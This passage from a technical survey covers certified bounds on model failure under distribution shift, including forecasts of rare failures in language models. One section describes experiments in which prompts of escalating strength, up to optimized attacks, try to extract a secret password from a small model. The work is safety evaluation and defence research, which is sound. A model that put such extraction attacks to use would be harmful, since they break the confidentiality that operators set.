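Birghila and colleagues calculate how heavy the tail can be within a ball around a reference distribution. For a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$, they use the ground metric $|x^s - y^s|$, where $s$ is at least 1 and below the reference distribution's tail index. The worst-case probability of exceeding a large $x$ is then about $\rho x^{-s}$, so the worst-case tail index is $s$ whatever the reference index. Moving probability $m$ from ordinary values out to $x$ adds about $m x^s$ to the Wasserstein distance, so the adversary can move about $\rho / x^s$, and it hardly matters how rare such values were before. For the same reason,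 a Wasserstein ball of order $r$ with the ordinary metric $|x-y|$ has a worst-case index of $r$ if the reference tail is lighter than a tail of index $r$.

In f-divergence balls, the reference tail can still affect the worst-case probability, depending on how fast $f(t)$ grows. Birghila and colleagues show that a chi-square ball halves the reference tail index. More generally, if $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$ with $k > 1$, the ball multiplies the index by $(k-1)/k$, and so does a ball defined by the Rényi divergence of order $k$. In a KL ball, the worst-case probability of exceeding $x$ is about $\rho/(\beta \ln x)$, which falls more slowly than any power of $x$. Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, gives the same result. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence and triangle discrimination, as for total variation, the worst-case probability does not approach zero as $x$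 grows.

The next table applies the exact formulas to a reference distribution whose values exceed $x$ with probability $x^{-4}$, for $x \ge 1$. The radius is 0.1 on every scale.

| Ball | Worst-case probability above 100 | Worst-case probability above 1,000 | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | 0.000001% | 0.0000000001% | 4 |
| Chi-square | 0.0032% | 0.000032% | 2 |
| $W_1$, ordinary metric | 0.11% | 0.010% | 1 |
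| KL | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0 (falls like $1/\ln x$) |
| Total variation | 10% | 10% | 0 (does not fall) |

Equal radii don't represent equal shifts across rows, so it is more useful to compare values within each row. Under KL, the worst-case probability of a value ten times as large is only slightly lower, even though that value is 10,000 times as rare under the reference distribution.

The forecasts of Jones and colleagues assume an exponential tail, which is lighter than any power of $x$. In *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) show that for such a tail, the worst case stays light in a Rényi ball of any order above 1 but is heavy in a KL ball of any positive radius, falling roughly as $1/x$ (index 1). If the reference scores are exponential with mean 1, the score exceeded with probability one in a million is 13.8. Its worst-case value is about 25 in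 a chi-square ball of radius 0.1, which corresponds to Rényi order 2, and about 100,000 in a KL ball of the same radius. Blanchet and Murthy consider KL too pessimistic for extrapolating tails and let analysts choose the order according to how much they distrust the fitted model.

The bounds can be moderate if the ball is chosen suitably. Birghila and colleagues estimated a tail index of 2.03 from 2,167 large Danish fire insurance claims. They computed the worst case in a Wasserstein ball with $s = 1.5$ and in a ball for a power divergence of order 2.86. Both worst-case tails were only slightly heavier than the 95% confidence limits of the fitted model. They had chosen the order 2.86 to match the end of the confidence interval for the index, which partly explains the agreement.

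### Forecast errors on language models

Forecasts can fall short even when the population doesn't shift. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the line-fitting method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The score was the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. They evaluated eleven open-weight models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, repeatedly drawing 44 prompts for the forecast and a larger deployment set from the same pool.

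For all eleven models, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had the smallest factor and the largest Gemma 3 model had the largest, but the error did not grow steadily with model size in either family tested.

One way for this to happen is that the larger set contains a rare kind of prompt that the smaller one lacks. If a kind makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts, $M$ test prompts miss it and $N$ deployment prompts include it with probability

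$$(1-\varepsilon)^M\,\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\big].$$

If 1 in 1,000 prompts is of the rare kind, there is a 96% chance that 44 test prompts include none of that kind while 10,000 deployment prompts include at least one. The fitted line then describes only the common prompts. A shift that makes the rare kind more frequent in deployment than in testing makes this problem worse.

When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 50,000, however, the average forecast was too high for four of five scores, including response length and a toxicity rating. Some of these scores seem to approach a maximum, where the tail flattens and the line overshoots. A fixed safety margin would therefore be too small for some scores and unnecessary for others.

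They also tested a real difference between the test and deployment prompts. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, a password and told it never to reveal it. The prompts were attempts to extract the password, from several families ranging from mild requests to optimized attacks. In the original experiment, they split all the prompts at random. In the shifted version, the 44 test prompts came only from the mildest family and the 891 deployment prompts from the others.

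The mean squared error of the forecast, measured in orders of magnitude, rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so a typical error grew from a factor of about 60 to about 5,000. Over ten runs with seven held-out passwords each, the shifted forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. This shift is large because the two sets share no prompt family. The experiment shows how badly an extrapolation can fail when the test prompts are milder than those in deployment, but it doesn't test the tiny distances of Proposition 5.

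### Limiting how much the tail can grow

A direct limit on the tail avoids the problem. Suppose that, for every high score $t$, the share of deployment prompts scoring above $t$ is at most $C$ times the share of reference prompts scoring above $t$. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the one-in-$N$ score in deployment is then at most the one-in-$CN$ score under the reference distribution, so the developer can forecast for $CN$ prompts instead of $N$.

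A cap on the probability ratio guarantees this condition. With an exponential tail, a cap of 10, as in the hospital example, adds only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ to the worst score, whatever the size of the deployment. In Proposition 5's example with $D = 10$, the ratio reaches 44,000, so a cap of 10 would exclude that shift.

The assumption is strong because it must hold even for the rarest prompts. A new type of attack would violate it, and a shift from routine dose questions to unusual drug combinations could too. Errors in the fitted line also carry over to the forecast for $CN$ prompts, so Schwarzer and Niekum do not present the forecast as an upper confidence limit.

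Under an infinity-Wasserstein bound of $D$ on the scores, the one-in-$N$ score rises by at most $D$ for every $N$. This bound would suit a deployment in which each prompt changes slightly, for example through typing errors, if the developer could bound the effect on every score. A developer with samples from both distributions can compare their scores only as far into the tail as both samples reach, and has to assume that the bound holds beyond that point.

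### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum mainly propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. At each training step, they split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. Because a model could become more predictable by failing more often, they block the part of each update that would directly raise a prompt's risk. In earlier runs without this safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

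In the experiment with different prompt families, training reduced the forecast's squared error from 13.83 to 0.455, a typical error of about a factor of 5. Training also lowered the highest probability of revealing the password by 21 orders of magnitude on average. A simple correction to the forecast, fitted on other passwords without changing the model, reduced the squared error to 1.18, or about a factor of 12. Much of the accuracy improvement therefore did not require training, but only training made the model safer.

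On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first training runs ruined the model's ordinary replies. A gentler version of the training, which limited how far the scores could move, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. The resulting models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The test and deployment prompts again came from the same pool.

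Training against a shift requires samples from the expected deployment distribution. In the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum trained on the same prompt families that later appeared in deployment, with different passwords. They did not test the trained model's forecasts on a family of attacks that the developer had not anticipated.

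## Experiments: certificates computed for trained models

The formulas for yes/no failures require only a failure rate, so a tester can apply them to any network. Graded losses are harder because the exact worst case depends on the whole distribution of the loss. Weber and colleagues found a bound for Hellinger balls that requires only the mean, the variance and the largest possible value of the loss. They treat the network as a black box, and in 2022 they used the bound to certify much larger models than earlier methods could handle.

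### The Gram-matrix certificate

The derivation represents each distribution by the square root of its density, $\psi_P = \sqrt{P(x)}$. The squares integrate to 1, so $\psi_P$ is a vector of length 1 in a space of functions, and the inner product of two such vectors is

$$a = \langle \psi_P, \psi_Q\rangle = 1 - h^2,$$

where $h$ is the Hellinger distance. Let the loss $\ell$ have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ under the reference distribution $P$, and let it never exceed $M$. Write $g = M - \ell$ for the amount by which the loss falls short of its maximum, and $m = M - \mu$ for the mean of $g$ under $P$.

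Now take the three vectors $\psi_Q$, $\psi_P$ and $g\psi_P$. Their Gram matrix, which lists all their inner products, is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & a & b \\ a & 1 & m \\ b & m & m^2+\sigma^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \langle \psi_Q, g\psi_P\rangle.$$

A Gram matrix never has a negative determinant. Here the determinant is $(1-a^2)\sigma^2 - (b - am)^2$, so $b$ is at least $am - \sigma\sqrt{1-a^2}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also gives $b^2 \le m\,\mathbb{E}_Q[g]$. Together these limit how small the average of $g$ can become under the deployment distribution $Q$, and therefore how large the average loss can become. The result is Theorem 2.2 of the paper, which applies to every $Q$ within Hellinger distance $\rho$ of $P$:

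$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \mu + 2C_\rho\,\sigma + \rho^2(2-\rho^2)\left[M - \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{M-\mu}\right], \qquad C_\rho = (1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}.$$

The theorem requires

$$\rho^2 \le 1 - \left[1 + \frac{(M-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\right]^{-1/2}.$$

This condition keeps the lower limit on $b$ nonnegative, so squaring it is valid. At the largest permitted radius the bound equals $M$, so larger radii would give no useful bound.

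For a yes/no failure, $M = 1$, $\mu = p$ and $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$. The bracket becomes $1-2p$ and the bound becomes

$$p + 2C_\rho\sqrt{p(1-p)} + \rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2p),$$

which is the exact Hellinger formula given earlier with its square multiplied out. The radius condition becomes $\rho^2 \le 1-\sqrt p$, the point at which the exact worst case reaches 1. For most graded losses the two inequalities can't both be tight, and the bound is somewhat too high.

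The choice of $M$ can matter more than the variance. For the version of the hospital's chatbot that fails with probability 5% on every dose question, the smaller variance lowers the bound only from 12.0% to 10.5% at the hospital's Hellinger distance of 0.227, because the ball still contains distributions with new prompts on which the chatbot always fails. If the developer could show that the chatbot fails no more than 5% of the time on any prompt, $M$ would be 0.05 and the bound would be 1.0%, which is the hospital's actual failure rate.

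With $n$ test inputs, Weber and colleagues replace the unknown mean and standard deviation with upper confidence limits. With probability at least $1-\delta$, both of the following hold:

$$\mu \le \hat\mu + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad \sigma \le \hat\sigma + M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

Putting these two limits into the theorem gives the finite-sample certificate. Their Corollary 3.1, as printed, leaves out the margin for the mean, so at radius 0 it gives the sample average with no allowance for sampling error. Substituting the limits directly, as their proof does, keeps that margin.

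These limits apply to any bounded loss but are loose for rare failures. After 10,000 tests without a failure, at 95% confidence and a radius of 0.1, they give a certificate of 4.1%, compared with 2.5% from the exact binomial limit.

### Certificates for image and text classifiers

Weber and colleagues computed certificates at 99% confidence for four classifiers: EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), BERT on 2,000 Yelp reviews, and DeBERTa on 10,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They describe the ImageNet result as the first non-vacuous certificate of this kind at that scale. The computation uses only the losses on a test set, so the size of the network hardly affects it.

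They present the certificates as curves, but for classification error the formula determines where each curve ends. The next table ignores sampling error.

| Error in testing | Worst case at radius 0.1 | At radius 0.2 | At radius 0.3 | Radius at which it reaches 50% | Radius at which it reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 14.0% | 25.4% | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 12.9% | 23.8% | 36.9% | 0.39 | 0.88 |
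| 15% | 26.4% | 39.7% | 54.0% | 0.27 | 0.78 |

A certificate can therefore be strictly non-vacuous up to a radius of about 0.8 or 0.9 but already too high to act on at radii well below 0.3. Sampling error adds to the certified values. For the Yelp reviews, the margin for the mean alone is 3.6 percentage points.

The same method covers the AUC score, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Because this score depends on pairs of inputs, the certificate has to use a larger radius. If each class shifts by a Hellinger distance of 0.2, the distribution of pairs can shift by 0.28.

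To compare certificates with measured errors, Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random class distributions on CIFAR-10 and Yelp. They made some classes rarer, removed others and added classes that had been absent. When only the class proportions change, the Hellinger distance can be computed directly from the old and new proportions. The measured errors stayed well within the certified limits. Weber and colleagues say this is because random shifts are unlikely to be the worst case, and because the ball also contains many shifts that change more than the class proportions.

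Weber and colleagues also tested the certificate on coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the reference data, digits 0 to 4 are green and 5 to 9 are red, so a classifier trained to separate the two groups learns to rely on colour. The second set swaps the colours, and the classifier fails on it. They mixed the two sets in different proportions and found the certificate quite tight.

The certificate is tight because the mixture used in the experiment is the worst distribution in the ball. If a share $\varepsilon$ of digits has swapped colours and the classifier gets all of those wrong and all the others right, its error is exactly $\varepsilon$. The swapped digits never occur in the reference data, so at the mixture's Hellinger distance the certificate for a classifier with no errors in testing is also $\varepsilon$.

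Three quite different shifts happen to lie at the same Hellinger distance, 0.227, and the formula gives these results for them.

| Shift | Error in testing | Worst case in the ball | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose questions rise from 2% to 20% | 0.1% | 12.0% | 1.0% |
| One of ten equally common classes disappears | 5% | 27.1% | at most 5.6% |
| 10% of digits have swapped colours | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

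Removing a class can raise the average error from 5% to at most 5.6%, even if the classifier made no mistakes on that class. So the gap between the certificate and the actual error depends on the kind of shift, which can't be determined from the radius.

A theorem guarantees that measured errors stay below the bound, apart from sampling error, so these experiments mainly check the calculation and show how far below the bound the errors fall. They can't show that a real deployment lies inside a given ball. Weber and colleagues knew the size of every shift because they constructed it themselves. A developer facing only a covariate shift could in principle estimate the Hellinger distance from unlabelled deployment inputs, but Weber and colleagues say this remains largely an open problem for realistic data.

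### Wasserstein certificates for smooth networks

Earlier certificates for neural networks mostly used Wasserstein balls and required the network to be smooth. The simplest kind, which Weber and colleagues take from Cranko and colleagues (2021), uses a Lipschitz constant $K$, which bounds how much the loss can change when an input moves by one unit. A $W_1$ shift of $\rho$ can then raise the average loss by at most $K\rho$.

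Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) start from the dual problem, where the bound for each input is the maximum of the loss minus a penalty for distance. This maximum is hard to find for a neural network because a search can stop at a local maximum. They make the function concave by using squared distance as the transport cost and setting the penalty weight $\lambda$ to at least the Lipschitz constant of the loss's gradient. An ordinary search then finds the global maximum, but $\lambda$ can no longer take its best value, and the bound grows with the radius at a rate of at least that constant.

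Both constants are hard to compute for a deep network. Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for networks with the common ReLU activation, so testers use an upper limit, which they get by multiplying the constants of the layers. If each layer can at most double the distance between two inputs, the limit is 8 for three layers and 1,024 for ten. The limit on the gradient's constant grows faster, from 112 to about 2.1 million. With the loss that Weber and colleagues used, which ranges from 0 to 1, the second method would become vacuous when every input moved by 0.12 for the three-layer network and by 0.0009 for the ten-layer one. The network may be far smoother than these limits imply, since there may be no two inputs whose distance every layer increases as much as it can.

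Weber and colleagues compared the methods on synthetic data with two classes. Inputs in each class follow a normal distribution in the plane with standard deviation 1, centred at $(2,0)$ for one class and $(-2,0)$ for the other. The shift moves every input by the same vector $\delta$, which gives

$$W_2 = \lVert\delta\rVert, \qquad h = \sqrt{1-e^{-\lVert\delta\rVert^2/8}}.$$

The experiments used small trained networks of different widths and depths, with smooth activations and weights normalized to keep the layers' constants small. All the bounds approached the test loss as the distribution shift shrank to zero. Sinha and colleagues' certificate quickly became vacuous as the shift grew, and both Wasserstein certificates loosened as the networks became larger. The Hellinger certificate barely changed with network size, because it depends on the network only through the mean and variance of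 its loss.

The comparison uses pure translations, and its outcome depends on how spread out the data are. Moving every input by 0.1 gives a Hellinger distance of only 0.035 when the standard deviation is 1. If the standard deviation in that direction were 0.01, the Hellinger distance would be almost exactly 1 and the Hellinger certificate would be vacuous, while the Wasserstein distance would still be 0.1. Photographs often vary little in some directions, so a slight change in a camera could have this effect. The experiment therefore shows that Lipschitz limits are a weakness of the earlier methods, but not that Hellinger balls are generally better when inputs are translated.

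### Adding noise to avoid Lipschitz constants

In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) obtain a Wasserstein certificate that doesn't rely on the network's own smoothness. They add random noise to each input before passing it to the network. Two nearby inputs then produce overlapping distributions of noisy inputs, so the average accuracy on them can't differ much for any network.

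Suppose inputs at distance $d$ give noisy distributions whose total variation distance is at most $\psi(d)$, for a concave function $\psi$. Averaging over a transport plan shows that a $W_1$ shift of $\rho$ can lower the accuracy by at most $\psi(\rho)$. For normal noise with standard deviation $s$,

$$\psi(\rho) = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\rho}{2\sqrt2\, s}\right).$$

A shift of a quarter of the noise level therefore lowers accuracy by at most 9.9 percentage points, and a shift equal to the noise level lowers it by at most 38.3 points. More noise makes the guarantee decline more slowly as the shift grows, but it can also reduce the accuracy at radius 0. The guarantee applies to the network with noise added, so the developer has to deploy that version.

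Kumar and colleagues computed certificates for ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-10. For colour shifts, they measured distance by how many times each colour channel doubles or halves in intensity, and added noise to these colour-shift parameters instead of to the pixels. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds. In one variant, the network receives a single colour channel chosen at random. Its certified accuracy stayed at 87.1% at every radius because a colour shift only rescales the channel, and normalization undoes the rescaling.

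They also used ordinary pixel distance to certify accuracy against an attacker whose average change per image is limited. The certified accuracy was well above an undefended network's accuracy under such an attack.

However, the colour-shift ball is narrow. The distance between two images is infinite unless one is a recoloured version of the other with the same label, so even a small change in the proportion of cats falls outside a ball of any finite radius. Kumar and colleagues suggest that fixed distances like theirs may not suit more complex shifts, such as changes in weather or facial expression.

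### Prediction sets that avoid the worst case

Some later work on conformal prediction gives up part of the guarantee to get smaller prediction sets. *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) starts from a bound on the coverage gap, the difference between actual and intended coverage. If the calibration scores have density at most $L$ and their Wasserstein distance from the deployment scores is $W$, the gap is at most $\sqrt{2LW}$. The bound can be loose for small shifts. For calibration scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.005 allows a gap of 10 percentage points.

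Xu and colleagues train the model to reduce the distance instead of widening the prediction sets to cover this gap. Their training data come from several sources, such as different road segments. They reweight the calibration data to match the inputs from each source, then penalize any remaining difference between the score distributions. At prediction time they reweight again to match the deployment inputs, so the method needs a sample of those inputs but not their labels.

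The experiments tested the method on six regression datasets, covering aircraft wing noise, traffic speeds in three areas, and the spread of influenza in the United States and Japan. The deployment sets were random mixtures of 3 or 10 sources. The baseline was a worst-case method that guarantees coverage for every such mixture. Averaged over target coverages from 10% to 90%, the method's prediction sets were 37% smaller than the baseline's, with a coverage gap of 3.2%.

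Part of that reduction in set size came from losing the guarantee. When they lowered the promised coverage to a level they could prove and gave the worst-case method the same target, their sets were 26.9% smaller on average. The advantage disappeared on the Seattle traffic data, and on the wing data their sets were larger. Penalizing the distance makes the model's predictions less accurate, which widens the sets again. The worst case here is over mixtures of known sources. Protecting against a whole Wasserstein ball could enlarge the sets more, but the experiment doesn't measure this.

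Xu and colleagues also checked which distance best tracks the coverage gap. The rank correlation between the Wasserstein distance of the scores and the average gap ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. It was higher than the correlation for total variation on five of the six datasets and for KL divergence on all six.

### Language models

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) applied a Hellinger certificate to text generation. The system retrieves example texts related to a request and gives both to the language model Llama-2-7b. The loss is 1 minus ROUGE-L, which measures how much the output overlaps with a reference text, so the loss measures writing quality, not whether the output is harmful.

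They computed certificates at 90% confidence on four datasets, with tasks such as writing subject lines for e-mails and turning structured data into sentences. To create shifts of known size, they reweighted the test samples. The observed average loss stayed below the certificate, which rose roughly linearly with the radius and remained non-trivial up to a radius of 0.2. The hospital's shift of 0.227 would have been just outside that range.

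Some of this looseness is avoidable. Kang and colleagues leave out the subtracted variance term in Weber and colleagues' theorem, which usually makes only a small difference. They also add two unnecessary steps after bounding the expected loss under the shifted distribution. They bound the average loss in an imaginary sample from that distribution, then work back to the expected loss. With 1,000 calibration samples, each of these steps can loosen the bound by 4 to 5 percentage points.

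Newer guarantees for language models mostly assume that the distribution stays the same. In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) bound the average unsafety of a model's responses, as judged by a second model that also makes the first one rewrite unsafe passages. Their bound has the same form as *C-RAG*'s bound without a shift, and neither of their two certification theorems includes a radius. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) allows for a shift in a system that solves reasoning problems and withholds low-confidence answers. The expected rate of wrong answers given to users rises by at most the total variation distance between the old and new problem distributions, which gives the familiar bound $p+\rho$.

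Other papers use the same mathematics for different purposes. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) searches for the prompt with the best worst-case performance over an f-divergence ball, to choose a prompt rather than certify one. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) derives a Wasserstein bound for models that learn a task from examples in their prompt, and works it out for a simplified linear transformer and normally distributed tasks. This setting is still far from a deployed chatbot.

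Developers more often recalibrate after a change. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a threshold to keep a model's risk of error below 10%, then changed the prompt template to ask for step-by-step reasoning. The risk rose to 20.3%, and recalibrating on examples with the new template lowered it to 6.7%.

Recalibration requires noticing the change and collecting new labels. In tests where the correct outcomes changed but the inputs did not, *Available Guardrails* found that monitoring with 2,000 probes detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time. At a 5% shift, recalibrating with new labels restored precision to 0.913, but the system answered only about half as many requests as before. At 10%, the recalibrated system stopped answering requests.

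## Narrower sets of shifts

Much of the gap between certificates and measured errors arises because certificates cover shifts that nobody expects, such as one that makes exactly the failing inputs more common. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) notes that the gap disappears when the real shift is in the worst-case direction, but that real shifts are often in other directions.

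A developer can lower the bound by ruling out some of the distributions in the ball. If $\mathcal S$ is the set of distributions that the developer considers possible, then

$$\sup\{Q(A) : D(Q,P)\le\rho,\; Q\in\mathcal S\} \;\le\; \sup\{Q(A) : D(Q,P)\le\rho\},$$

because the left side searches fewer distributions. The lower bound is valid only if the deployment distribution lies in $\mathcal S$ as well as in the ball, so each restriction adds an assumption.

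### Three groups of users

Suppose a chatbot has three groups of users, and it fails on 0.1% of prompts from the first, 0.5% from the second and 4% from the third. The groups send 70%, 20% and 10% of the test prompts, so the overall failure rate is 0.57%. The worst-case failure rate in a KL ball of radius 0.1 is 6.5%.

Suppose that only the groups' shares can change, while the prompts within each group keep their old mix. The adversary's best choice is to make the new shares proportional to $\pi_i e^{t r_i}$, where $\pi_i$ is a group's old share and $r_i$ is its failure rate. Setting $t$ so that the KL divergence is 0.1 gives a worst-case failure rate of 1.17%.

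| | Tested | Worst case, only shares change | Worst case, full ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group: share and failure rate | 70%, 0.1% | 56.3%, 0.1% | 66.6%, 1.2% |
| Second group | 20%, 0.5% | 18.1%, 0.5% | 19.9%, 5.7% |
| Third group | 10%, 4% | 25.6%, 4% | 13.6%, 33.5% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.57% | 1.17% | 6.5% |

In the full ball, the adversary barely changes the groups' shares and raises the failure rate mainly by making failing prompts more common within each group. When it can change only the shares, the overall failure rate can't exceed 4% at any radius, but in the full ball the worst-case rate passes 4% at a radius of 0.044.

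Another way to narrow the set is to limit how much any one group's share can grow. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) combines an f-divergence limit on the group shares with a cap on the ratio of each group's new share to its old one. If no group's share can more than double, the worst-case failure rate in the example falls to 1.00%.

### Changes in labels only or inputs only

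In a label shift, the proportions of the correct answers change, but the inputs that go with each answer keep their distribution. For example, a disease might become more common while its symptoms stay the same. The calculation is the same as for the three user groups, with classes in their place, so the worst case can't exceed the failure rate of the worst class. Weber and colleagues state the inequality above for label shift and note that it also holds for covariate shift. A new variant of the disease could violate the assumption that each class looks the same as before.

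Assuming a covariate shift may not lower the bound. If each input either always fails or never fails, the adversary can shift weight to the failing inputs by changing only the input distribution, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. The assumption helps when the same input sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds, as with the hospital chatbot, which has a 5% chance of failing on every dose question.

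### Subpopulations of a minimum size

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the test population. This is the earlier ratio cap of $1/\alpha$, except that the adversary can favour people only according to attributes $Z$ that the developer chooses, such as age and race.

Let $\mu(Z)$ be the average loss among people with attributes $Z$. The worst-case loss is the average of $\mu(Z)$ over the worst share $\alpha$ of the population:

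$$W_\alpha = \min_\eta\Big\{\eta + \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mu(Z)-\eta)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

The choice of attributes can greatly change the worst case. In the three-group example with $\alpha = 5\%$, the worst case is 0.57% if $Z$ carries no information about failures, 4% if $Z$ is the user group, and 11.4% if $Z$ identifies every failing prompt.

Test data contain individual losses but not $\mu(Z)$, so Li and colleagues use a two-stage estimate. They first train a model on one part of the data to predict the loss from $Z$. On the other part, they average the highest share $\alpha$ of predictions and correct this average by the difference between actual and predicted losses in that share. They then swap the two parts, repeat the procedure, and average the results. They prove that, for large samples, the estimate's error shrinks at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate even if the prediction model's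 error shrinks more slowly.

Apart from sampling error, the corrected estimate is the actual average loss in the share selected using the model. This can't exceed the true worst case, but it can fall below it if the selected share leaves out a group with higher losses. Li and colleagues prove error bounds for finite samples, but these contain an unspecified constant and grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$. In practice, the method therefore gives an estimate with an approximate confidence interval.

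They applied it to 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients. They compared four models that predict the dose and let $Z$ include all the available patient data. For the worst 5% of patients, the squared error was up to six times the average. Linear regression did about as well as the more complex models even on these patients. This supports using the simpler model, but all four models predict poorly for some patients.

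In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether the method could be used to choose a model for future data. They compared four classifiers of land use in satellite images, all of which had similar accuracy on images from before 2014. Three had been pretrained on ImageNet, and the fourth used CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and texts.

| Model | Accuracy, older images | Average loss, older images | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
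|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |

The DenseNet with invariant training had the lowest average loss on older images but also the lowest overall accuracy on later ones. The CLIP-based model, which did best on later images, had the smallest worst-case loss over subpopulations, also calculated from older images. This is encouraging evidence for using worst-case loss to rank models, although Li and colleagues included CLIP because earlier work had already found it robust. When they added the correct label to $Z$, the worst-case loss rose considerably for every model.

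### Using an estimate of the shift

A developer who has unlabelled inputs from deployment can estimate how the population has changed, for example by training a classifier to distinguish those inputs from test inputs. If the classifier gives input $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$ of coming from deployment, then $w_0(x) = \hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$ estimates the probability ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$, up to a constant factor when the samples differ in size. The estimate may be too inaccurate to use directly for reweighting.

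Gui and colleagues use only the ordering of inputs by $w_0$. Their isotonic constraint requires that the true ratio never decrease as $w_0$ increases. An adversary can then add weight to failing inputs only to the extent that they lie in regions that seem to have become more common in deployment.

To calculate the worst case, Gui and colleagues replace the failure rate with its isotonic projection, which is the closest function in mean square that never decreases as $w_0$ increases. They prove that one can then drop the constraint and solve the ordinary problem for the ball. With sample data, one computes the projection by sorting the inputs by $w_0$ and averaging neighbouring failure rates wherever they are out of order.

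Suppose the estimate for the three user groups shows the second growing most, followed by the third and then the first. In increasing order of $w_0$, the failure rates are 0.1%, 4% and 0.5%. The last two are out of order, so the projection replaces both with their weighted average, $(0.1\times4\%+0.2\times0.5\%)/0.3 = 1.67\%$. At a KL radius of 0.1, the adversary can raise the combined share of these two groups from 30% to 51.5%, and the worst-case failure rate is 0.91%. If the third group had grown least and the first most, the projection would replace all three rates with their weighted average, 0.57%, and the bound would stay at that value for any radius.

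Gui and colleagues tested the method on Portuguese wines, using conformal prediction to give a range for each wine's quality score from its chemical measurements. White wines were the reference data and red wines the deployment data. They estimated $w_0$ from only 50 wines of each colour and aimed for 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction and a version that reweighted the data by $w_0$ both fell short of the target. The full KL ball gave extremely wide ranges, and its coverage approached 100% while the radius was still below 0.1. The isotonic method reached 90% without much wider ranges, and its results depended less on the radius.

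In simulations with 20 input variables, the full ball gave ranges much wider than necessary, even when its radius was far below the true KL divergence. The isotonic method, given the true divergence, gave ranges about as wide as those from a method given the exact ratio. Both worst-case methods assume covariate shift, and the isotonic one also needs deployment inputs, which a developer may not have before launch. Gui and colleagues provide a looser bound for cases where the ordering is only approximately right.

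### Shifts with named parameters

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, argue that a minimum subpopulation size can still allow implausible shifts. In their example, a model predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. Doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) had proposed searching for the worst subpopulation separately within groups such as the sick and the healthy. If each subpopulation must contain at least 20% of its group, the worst case corresponds to a policy no hospital would adopt, in which every healthy patient gets the test and no sick patient does.

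Thams and colleagues instead ask the user to specify which conditional probabilities may change. For a yes/no variable $W$ that depends on other variables $Z$, they write

$$P_\delta(W=1\mid Z) = \sigma\big(\eta(Z)+\delta\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\eta(Z)$ is the log-odds in the test data and $\delta$ is the shift parameter. A single $\delta$ can represent a general increase in testing, and separate values for sick and healthy patients allow the two rates to change independently. Everything else, such as the distribution of test results among sick patients who have the test, stays fixed. The user then limits the length of the vector of all the parameters.

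Finding the exact worst case is hard because the loss can have many local maxima, so they use a second-order approximation around the test distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta^\top g + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

The gradient $g$ and the matrix of second derivatives $H$ can be estimated from test data without reweighting. For one yes/no variable with a single $\delta$, $g$ is the average covariance between the loss and $W$ given $Z$. A standard algorithm quickly finds the approximation's maximum over parameter vectors up to the chosen length.

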